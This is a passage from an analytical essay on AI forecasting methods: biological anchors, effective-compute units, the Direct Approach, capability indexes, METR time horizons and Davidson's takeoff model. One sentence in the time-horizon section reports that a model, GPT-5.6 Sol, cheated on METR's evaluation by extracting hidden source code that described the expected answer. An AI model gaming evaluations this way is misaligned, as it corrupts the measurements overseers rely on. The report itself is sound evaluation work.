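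This test is stronger evidence against Cotra's rate than against the premise. If efficiency had grown 3-fold a year, as later studies estimated for language models, the gain over those 15 years would be about 14 million-fold. It is much harder to be sure what the methods of 2006 could have done with that much more compute. But if a method stops improving beyond some scale, no amount of extra compute would let it match newer methods.

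Yudkowsky suspected that this was true of GPT, which directly contradicts the premise. He guessed that if developers scaled its exact design up to Cotra's brain-sized model, its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the performance he expected from GPT-4.

It fits awkwardly with his belief that Cotra's dates were too late. His imaginary opponents object that if the brute-force route doesn't work, an estimate of the compute it needs can't be predictably too high. He concedes that the objection has some merit, and replies that the calculation gives very little information about the date and that he has separate reasons to expect AGI sooner. One is that researchers look for routes that need less compute. By his reckoning, gradient descent, the method by which networks adjust their parameters, had already reduced the compute needed by ten orders of magnitude, from the amount evolution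 used towards the amount a single brain uses, and another paradigm could reduce it further.

### Cotra's provision and Karnofsky's reply

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes at length a section of Cotra's report on what happens if developers reach transformative AI by a different path. She argues that developers may find a cheaper route sooner, even if it belongs to a paradigm unrelated to modern machine learning. Each anchor also stands for a broad range of unknown routes of similar difficulty. Some of her advisers therefore considered her probabilities too low, but she kept them as central estimates because other considerations favored later dates.

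Cotra's numbers leave less room for a breakthrough than the text does. They cap the total compute saved by better algorithms at 2 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. A change as large as the one Yudkowsky attributes to gradient descent would exceed every cap, so a reader who expects one has to adjust the dates by judgement.

Karnofsky replies that the guess about GPT levelling off is the only part of the essay that addresses his argument for treating the forecast as a bound. That argument holds only if the brute-force route would work. He thinks a design fairly close to GPT, though not necessarily GPT itself, would probably work, given decades of further innovation and new training environments. Yudkowsky thinks it probably wouldn't. Neither gives much evidence, although the rest of their disagreement depends on this point.

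Karnofsky also answers the comparison with energy. He would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved systematically with the power it used, if it had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation has properties like these. This is a good reply because it relies on an observed relationship and doesn't require brains and chips to work alike. It is less useful if AI methods change, since the relationship might not hold for the new ones.

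Karnofsky thinks a 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 looks impressive beside the common assumption that AI was nowhere close. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues continued the argument with Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Cotra said someone might have given even odds at first to two hypotheses, that AI gets more interesting as compute grows or that it stays uninteresting until someone has a deep insight. She thought the evidence should move them strongly towards the first.

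Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's would seem to have captured most of what mattered when looked back on in 30 years. If it hadn't, he expected AGI much later, because he saw no other clear path to it. Yudkowsky rejects the model but expects AGI sooner. A forecaster who doubts the premise therefore has reason to be more uncertain about the date, but needs a further argument to move it earlier or later.

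### Whether old methods can use new compute

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued about specific cases, which Alexander collected in *Biological Anchors*. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the kind of search used in older chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, and whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that gave simple scripted replies, could be scaled up to compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which more compute helps, and that returns fall steeply beyond it. Newer methods convert compute into performance somewhat better, but much of their advantage is that they keep improving over a wider range of compute.

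In Paul Christiano's chess figures, whether hardware or software contributed more to the same 20 years of progress depends on the level of play used for the comparison. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A competitor could have won the same event with about 50 times less spending on compute by using modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost by using modern hardware, so hardware contributed more at that level. But the old algorithms basically can't reach the playing strength of 2015 by scaling up, so software contributed far more at the 2015 level.

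### The problem of units

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought Yudkowsky's strongest point was that Cotra should have modelled changes in how performance scales, not only how existing designs scale. If a new method changes how steeply capability rises with compute, effective compute no longer has a single value.

Davidson acknowledged this in a discussion with a reader. He imagined a paradigm in which doubling compute adds as much capability as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, so a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute would be ten times as steep.

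Suppose that an old and a new method both score 50 on some test at 10²⁶ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point for the old method and 10 for the new one:

| Actual training FLOP | Old method's score | New method's score | FLOP the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 50 | 50 | 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ | 51 | 60 | 10³⁶ |
| 10²⁸ | 52 | 70 | 10⁴⁶ |

A developer who used the old method at 10²⁶ FLOP switches to the new one at 10²⁷. In old units, effective compute rises by ten orders of magnitude, one from extra compute and nine from better software. In new units, it rises by only one, all from extra compute. At the recent growth rate of about one order of magnitude a year, the increase equals ten years of progress in old units and one year in new units. If researchers later double the new method's efficiency, effective compute rises by another 3 orders of magnitude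 in old units and 0.3 in new units.

The reader had asked Davidson whether every rise in capability is by definition a rise in effective compute, perhaps an infinite one. The rise would be infinite if the old method levelled off at 55 points, because no amount of compute would then take it to 60. Davidson answered that a new paradigm might bring more than ten orders of magnitude of progress measured in the old paradigm's units, but perhaps only a couple measured in its own.

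Both units are valid, but a forecaster has to choose one in advance. The requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is in 2020 units. A growth rate measured before the switch does not predict the nine orders of magnitude that the switch adds, and someone who knew only the new method would never record them. Once actual compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP, the figure in old units is 100,000 times Cotra's estimate for the whole of animal evolution, so it has lost most of its physical meaning.

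The best-measured change of this kind in language models, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, was much milder. In Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer's slope on a logarithmic scale is about 1.4 times as steep as the LSTM's, compared with ten times in Davidson's example. The premise leads to a modest error for changes like the transformer, but it gives little guidance if a change closer to Davidson's example is coming.

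### Researchers who expect a different paradigm

Byrnes expects something of that sort. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that human-level AI will come from a more brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks it will need far less compute than language models do and could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research. If he is right, extrapolating the size of the largest training run would barely help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

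François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, objects that developers measure skill rather than the ability to learn. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough training data, so a high score doesn't show that the system learns well. Effective compute is based on the skill a model reaches, but two models with the same score could have needed vastly different amounts of experience.

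Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start another AI company, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research after about five years of scaling. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said that models generalise far worse than people. He thinks the current way of using compute is reaching its limits, but he still wants large computers for research, so he departs less from the compute-centric framing than Byrnes does.

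### The evidence since 2021

Alexander returned to the dispute in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 and found that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted had not occurred. Scaling laws had mostly held. The clearest break in the trend was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but he considered this break too small to count. He thought one of Yudkowsky's arguments had worked, though. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would find a better method before the 2050s, so Cotra's date was too late in both cases.

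Reasoning models support Alexander's reading. They sped up progress on most of Epoch AI's measures, but they are still large neural networks, and Ho and Berg could approximately convert the gain from reasoning training into FLOP.

Yudkowsky used mixture of experts to illustrate how a fairly small shift could upset Cotra's calculation, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed. It has since become common in leading models, and researchers have estimated its value at between 2-fold and 20-fold. Its value can therefore be expressed in FLOP, although the amount is disputed. But Yudkowsky was right that such ideas would arrive faster than Cotra's rate allowed.

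His guess about GPT levelling off is harder to judge. Large neural networks have improved far beyond GPT-4, but much of that improvement came from post-training rather than from enlarging the 2020 design. Nobody has trained the original design at anything near the size Cotra had in mind, so it is still unknown whether 2020 methods would have been enough.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to measure what he thinks language models lack. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

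Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes the foundation's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

Defenders of the framing can say that large neural networks went from under 1% to 70% in eight months, using the standard setup, on a test designed to expose their weakness, and did so without being replaced by a different kind of system. Those who expect a new paradigm can say that the 30-point gap between the two setups suggests the top score depended partly on the setup. They can add that the score doesn't show how much practice on similar problems went into training, which Chollet's definition depends on.

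Neither score shows that compute was responsible. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data, effective compute rises about fivefold in eight months. Raising a score from 1% to 70% adds about 5.5 to its log-odds. On MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test that Mertens and colleagues analysed, a rise that large would take about seven orders of magnitude more compute. The two tests work differently, so the comparison is rough. If it is roughly right, either scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise about ten times as steeply with effective compute as scores on MMLU-Pro, or developers found something that helped with ARC-AGI-3 in particular. A defender of the compute-centric framing could reply that effective compute for this skill must have risen sharply, but that would be true of any improvement by definition, so it would predict nothing.

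Researchers could get better evidence by training models of several sizes with the methods of 2020 and of 2026, then testing both groups on unfamiliar games. If the newer methods save the same factor of compute at every size, the premise holds in its simplest form. If the factor grows with size, the problem of units applies, and the results would show how serious it is. If the older models level off at a score that the newer ones exceed, the premise is false for that ability, at least within the scales tested. Existing comparisons of old and new methods mostly use much smaller models and measure loss or scores on fairly easy benchmarks.

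The strongest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a system that matched the frontier after training on, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the estimate for Grok 4, without learning from a larger model's outputs. His view would be weakened most if developers automated the remaining cognitive work with large neural networks and a series of few-fold improvements. That outcome would count less against Yudkowsky, who conceded in 2021 that today's methods might produce AGI if it came soon enough.

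## Forecasts that replaced the brain with scaling laws and benchmarks

Cotra took her training target from the brain. Later forecasters kept her way of projecting the supply of compute but took their targets from measurements of language models.

### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach at Epoch AI in 2023, after Barnett had criticised Cotra's fixed growth rates. They ask how much text an expert must read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. If a model could write scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from real ones, it could presumably do much of the work of science, and Epoch AI thinks that would probably be transformative.

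The method depends on a property of loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, part of the loss, E, is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, comes from the model's own errors, and these give it away. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. Reading human text, this judge gains L − E units of evidence per token on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds. Real judges are slower, so:

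Tokens needed ≈ slowdown factor × evidence required / (L − E)

To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the ideal judge must reach odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If L − E is 0.1, the judge needs 2.2 / 0.1 = 22 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that people need 53 times as many, or about 1,200.

To estimate the training compute required, a forecaster works backwards from the length of text over which the model must pass for human. Epoch AI sets this length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a range it chose with the length of a scientific paper in mind. The geometric mean of that range is about 21,000 tokens. At that length, the model's reducible loss, L − E, has to fall to about 0.0055. With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, reaching this loss takes at least about 10³⁴ FLOP.

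Epoch AI treats such figures as a soft upper bound because, as with Cotra's estimate, developers may find a method that needs less compute. It lowers the requirement by cutting its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by two-sevenths. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP becomes roughly 3 × 10³¹. Combined with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, the adjusted distribution gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, whereas Cotra had given 8% before 2030. Epoch AI presents its result as what extrapolation implies, not necessarily what its researchers believe.

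The bound is very sensitive to its inputs. With these scaling exponents, multiplying the required length of text by ten multiplies the compute by about three million. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown factor are about 10 and 290, a difference that alone changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps its most subjective, because nobody has reliable data on how quickly trained judges spot a model's text. The scaling law also comes from internet text rather than scientific papers. The 10³⁴ FLOP run would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, thousands of times more than the whole Common Crawl archive.

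A deeper problem is that writing papers that pass for a scientist's may not be enough to do science, because a reader can't always tell a well-invented experiment from a real one. If it isn't enough, the figure isn't an upper bound.

### When loss and ability separate

The Direct Approach also assumes that pre-training loss is a good guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief scientist, disputes this for reasoning models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan's data also gave GPT-4.5 a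 lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but its capability score was 137, below o3's.

This loosens the Direct Approach's bound without refuting it. If reinforcement learning adds ability that loss doesn't measure, transformative AI could arrive well before a model's writing passes for human.

Loss and ability have also changed pace at different times. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Broad capability indexes show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's possible explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and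 that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. A forecaster who relied on loss would have missed much of the progress that came with reasoning models and would now see a sudden acceleration.

### Reading the target off benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues' 2025 paper. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The predicted score is:

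Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. All the abilities and difficulties are estimated together, so models that never took the same test can be compared through overlapping results from other models and benchmarks.

Forecasters usually assume that equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the frontier was at 161 points and rising by 15 a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase corresponds to 15 points.

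Physical training compute follows the index much less closely. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a person needs to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to human working time, and the 50% horizon is the working time at which the curve predicts 50% success. The horizon measures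 the difficulty of the work, and the AI usually takes less time than a person would.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors start without background knowledge of the project, so an employee who already knew it would probably finish sooner.

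Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that relates the horizon to effective compute but ignores this difference may treat an easy stretch of progress as typical.

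### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked in November 2025 what happens to the horizon if compute stops growing so fast. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and the speed of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute goes into experiments. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then over time:

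Growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

Both growth rates are measured in orders of magnitude per year. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that had doubled every 7 months doubles every 14 months.

The paper estimated the constant relating compute growth to time-horizon growth from OpenAI's data between 2018 and 2025, then applied it to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. On this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given date, so more of its doublings have to happen after the slowdown begins.

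The equation requires a constant return to training compute. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families fit this assumption reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, but the curve flattens somewhat at the top of that range. If the flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The forecast also holds only if AI does not speed up its own research, and this condition matters more than the curve's shape. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. They also tried a version in which human staff matter, and halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%, but this version doesn't include AI systems that multiply the research workforce.

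Time horizons have since grown faster than the forecast assumed. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with the roughly seven months on which the forecast was based. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. If each doubling takes 131 days, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. A slowdown in 2028 could still cause a long delay in reaching that horizon at 80% reliability.

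OpenAI's compute has kept growing at close to its earlier pace, so none of this tests what a slowdown would do. But horizons began to grow about 1.6 times as fast, which casts doubt on the constant. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, offers a partial explanation that involves compute. The post puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and expects that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

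The measurements that could settle this became unreliable at about the same time. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't support time-horizon estimates above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on work that needed judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

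Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even accurate horizons would mislead forecasters. He converted ECI scores into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he estimated from OpenAI's internal work. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But METR itself has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, so forecasters can't assume that an AI with a one-month horizon on METR's scale could do a month of ordinary research.

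### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, combines both kinds of input. Its model projects physical compute and software efficiency, multiplies them into effective compute, and uses the result to predict how well AI can write code and choose research directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the model in December and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

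At first, the group estimated the effective compute needed for full coding automation by extrapolating METR's horizons. But nobody knows what horizon corresponds to replacing a company's programmers, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

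In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They count this milestone as reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

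| What they extrapolate | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match recent acceleration | February 2027 |

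Of these five methods, only the full model takes projections of training and experimental compute as direct inputs. It also uses the number of human researchers, AI's coding uplift and the value of good research taste, which are not measures of compute. Effective compute still connects the parts of the model, but most of the evidence behind the new date concerns how AI helps researchers.

The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model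 had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched it, so the model's new date is based on a few runs that had previously been unlikely.

The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. Other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be little acceleration to attribute to AI. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't account for the acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

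The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have scaled up reasoning training a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep increasing through 2027.

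## Davidson's model of takeoff speed

In Cotra's forecast, algorithms and chips improve at set rates until somebody trains a transformative model, even if AI can already do a fifth of human work. Davidson built his 2023 model to include the effect of such AI on those rates. He used it mainly to estimate how long it will take to get from AI that can do a large part of people's work to AI that can do nearly all of it.

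Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. In the full version of his work, *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if organisations could profitably hand it over within a year of making this a priority, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Organisations don't need to have handed it over already. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

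A fast takeoff would leave people less time to act on warning signs. It would also leave less time for the technology to spread, so one company or country would be more likely to get far ahead.

### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In his central scenario, 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods is enough to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ FLOP is enough to train AGI.

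His evidence is weak, as he says, and it points in different directions:

- He doubts that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough for the 20% mark. If AGI takes 10³⁶, the gap is less than nine orders of magnitude.
- OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolated a long way, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute to train, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
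- If the first 20% of tasks need training examples lasting ten seconds and the hardest need examples lasting a month, the gap is more than five.

The tasks within a job are also hard to separate, so an AI that can take over a fifth of someone's job without a major reorganisation may need to be nearly as capable as one that can take over all of it. That would narrow the gap.

The comparison with brains is the least convincing of these arguments, because it treats ability as a single scale. Computers are already far better than people at some tasks and useless at others, so AI might automate 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest.

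### Crossing the gap without help from AI

The speed of crossing the gap is the growth rate of effective compute, which is the sum of the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and spending. Davidson splits spending into global spending on AI chips and the share of those chips that the largest training run uses. That share can rise quickly, but only up to a limit.

In his simplest version, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by 0.4 afterwards. If the share rises for three years, the largest run crosses 2.1 orders of magnitude in that time. The remaining 1.9 take nearly five more years at the slower rate, for an average of about 0.5 a year:

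4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 a year = 8 years

Halving the gap to two orders of magnitude would cut the time by more than half, to less than three years, because the share would still be rising throughout.

Davidson gets the growth rates of software and hardware from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas become harder to find as a field advances. His earlier report on economic growth for Open Philanthropy gives the main evidence: over 80 years, the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person grew at only a constant rate. The theory's usual equation, as it appears in *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, is:

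Growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research effort)^λ

Efficiency here means either software or FLOP per dollar. A positive φ makes each further gain harder than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The constant θ sets the overall pace. When research effort grows steadily, the equation settles into a simpler form:

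Growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ ÷ φ is the returns to research, called r for software. Davidson estimates that doubling cumulative research spending doubles software 1.25 times and doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software grows by 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Hardware progress responds more slowly to new spending. Even if annual spending on hardware research suddenly starts growing by 17% a year instead of 5%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year.

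The complete version, the Full Takeoff Model, adds further obstacles, such as the delay before a new chip design reaches production. With these obstacles, but still without help from AI, crossing the gap takes about 12 years.

### What automation adds

To estimate how much AI speeds things up, Davidson borrows a task-based production function from economics. It treats output as the combined result of many tasks:

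Output = (average over all tasks of (work done on each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. When ρ is negative, too little work on one task limits total output, even if the other tasks get much more. Davidson uses −0.5, based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. People move to the other half and can do twice as much work on each of those tasks. If AI merely keeps up with them, output doubles. If AI does an unlimited amount of work on its own half, output rises another 4-fold, to 8 times the original level, and then stops because people's tasks hold it back. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the limits are:

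Smallest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

Largest gain, with ρ at −0.5 = 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64, so most of the acceleration comes late in the process of automation.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three functions of this kind, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research, and software research. At each step, the size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. The three functions then determine how much the economy grows and how much chips and algorithms improve, and these changes make the next training run larger. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to its value and that spending on chips and research grows faster.

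Some work in the model needs equipment that neither human nor AI labour can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. The supply of chips for experiments similarly limits software research.

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simplest version, human investment only | 8 years |
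| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI programmed the model, ran it 10,000 times with different inputs and published a version that anyone can adjust. The median takeoff across these runs is shorter than the takeoff in the best-guess run for two reasons. First, a low training requirement combined with a wide gap often implies that AI can already do much more than it does. Davidson discarded such combinations, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, in many runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

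The 10th percentile is 0.8 years and the 90th is 12.5. Davidson then uses his judgement to widen the range to 0.3 to 20 years, allowing for sudden jumps in ability at the low end and practical delays at the high end. He keeps the median at three years.

Progress in the simulations is continuous but becomes very fast. Ten years before full automation, software takes a median of 2.9 years to double and world output takes 21 years. One year before, software doubles in about ten weeks and world output in about eight months. The doubling time for world output is too short, because the model assumes that businesses adopt AI as soon as it is good enough.

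Epoch AI estimates that effective compute has since grown by roughly one order of magnitude a year, about twice as fast as the simplest version assumes. At that rate, four orders of magnitude would take four years even if AI contributed nothing to research. But much of this growth comes from rising spending, and that rise has to slow down eventually.

### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

In Davidson's model, if AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster. If AGI needs only 100 times more effective compute than today's largest run, the compute gap to cross during takeoff can't be more than two orders of magnitude. The largest run would also use a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could cross much of the gap just by using more of them. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years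 to 1.7.

A second result seems to conflict with the first, because a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier if the compute needed for AGI is fixed. A wider gap puts the 20% mark closer to the present, so AI starts helping with research sooner. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

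Acceleration from early AI explains most of the difference between Davidson's dates and Cotra's. His median date for full automation is 2043, and he gives hers as 2053. He starts from her distribution of training requirements but raises it tenfold, because AGI is harder to achieve than transformative AI. In his best-guess scenario, acceleration from early AI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending by about two.

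Davidson also assumes that developers can make up for a smaller training run by running the trained model for longer. He calculates that by the time anyone can train a model with 10³⁶ FLOP, the world will have enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers could use some of that capacity to get AGI-level work out of less capable models, which brings the best-guess date forward by about another five years. Other parts of Davidson's model, such as delays in chip production, push the date back.

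### Limits and criticism

Davidson lists many limitations of his model. Besides ruling out new paradigms, it leaves out data and the environments in which AI practises tasks, and he says that including them could make takeoff slower or faster. It assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other work immediately, and that AI is put to use as soon as it is developed. Davidson expects only a few years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years between businesses using AI for 20% of tasks and using it for more than 95%. He thinks AI companies will adopt it much faster in their own research, where they face fewer regulations and no reluctant customers.

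An outside critic questioned how the code sets the compute needed to automate the first few percent of tasks. The program doesn't take this as a separate input but calculates it from the AGI requirement and the gap between that and the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 20% requirement at 10³² FLOP but decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected, which raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹. The requirement for automating 5% of tasks then falls about 12-fold, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Investors in the model therefore start increasing their spending rapidly about two and a half years earlier. In a version of the code that holds the early requirements fixed, takeoff in this scenario lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

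Davidson defended this by saying that if the harder tasks are bunched together, the easier ones probably are too. That is a reasonable guess, but it should be an input users can change. The published version builds it in, and so overstates how much sooner AGI arrives when the gap is wider.

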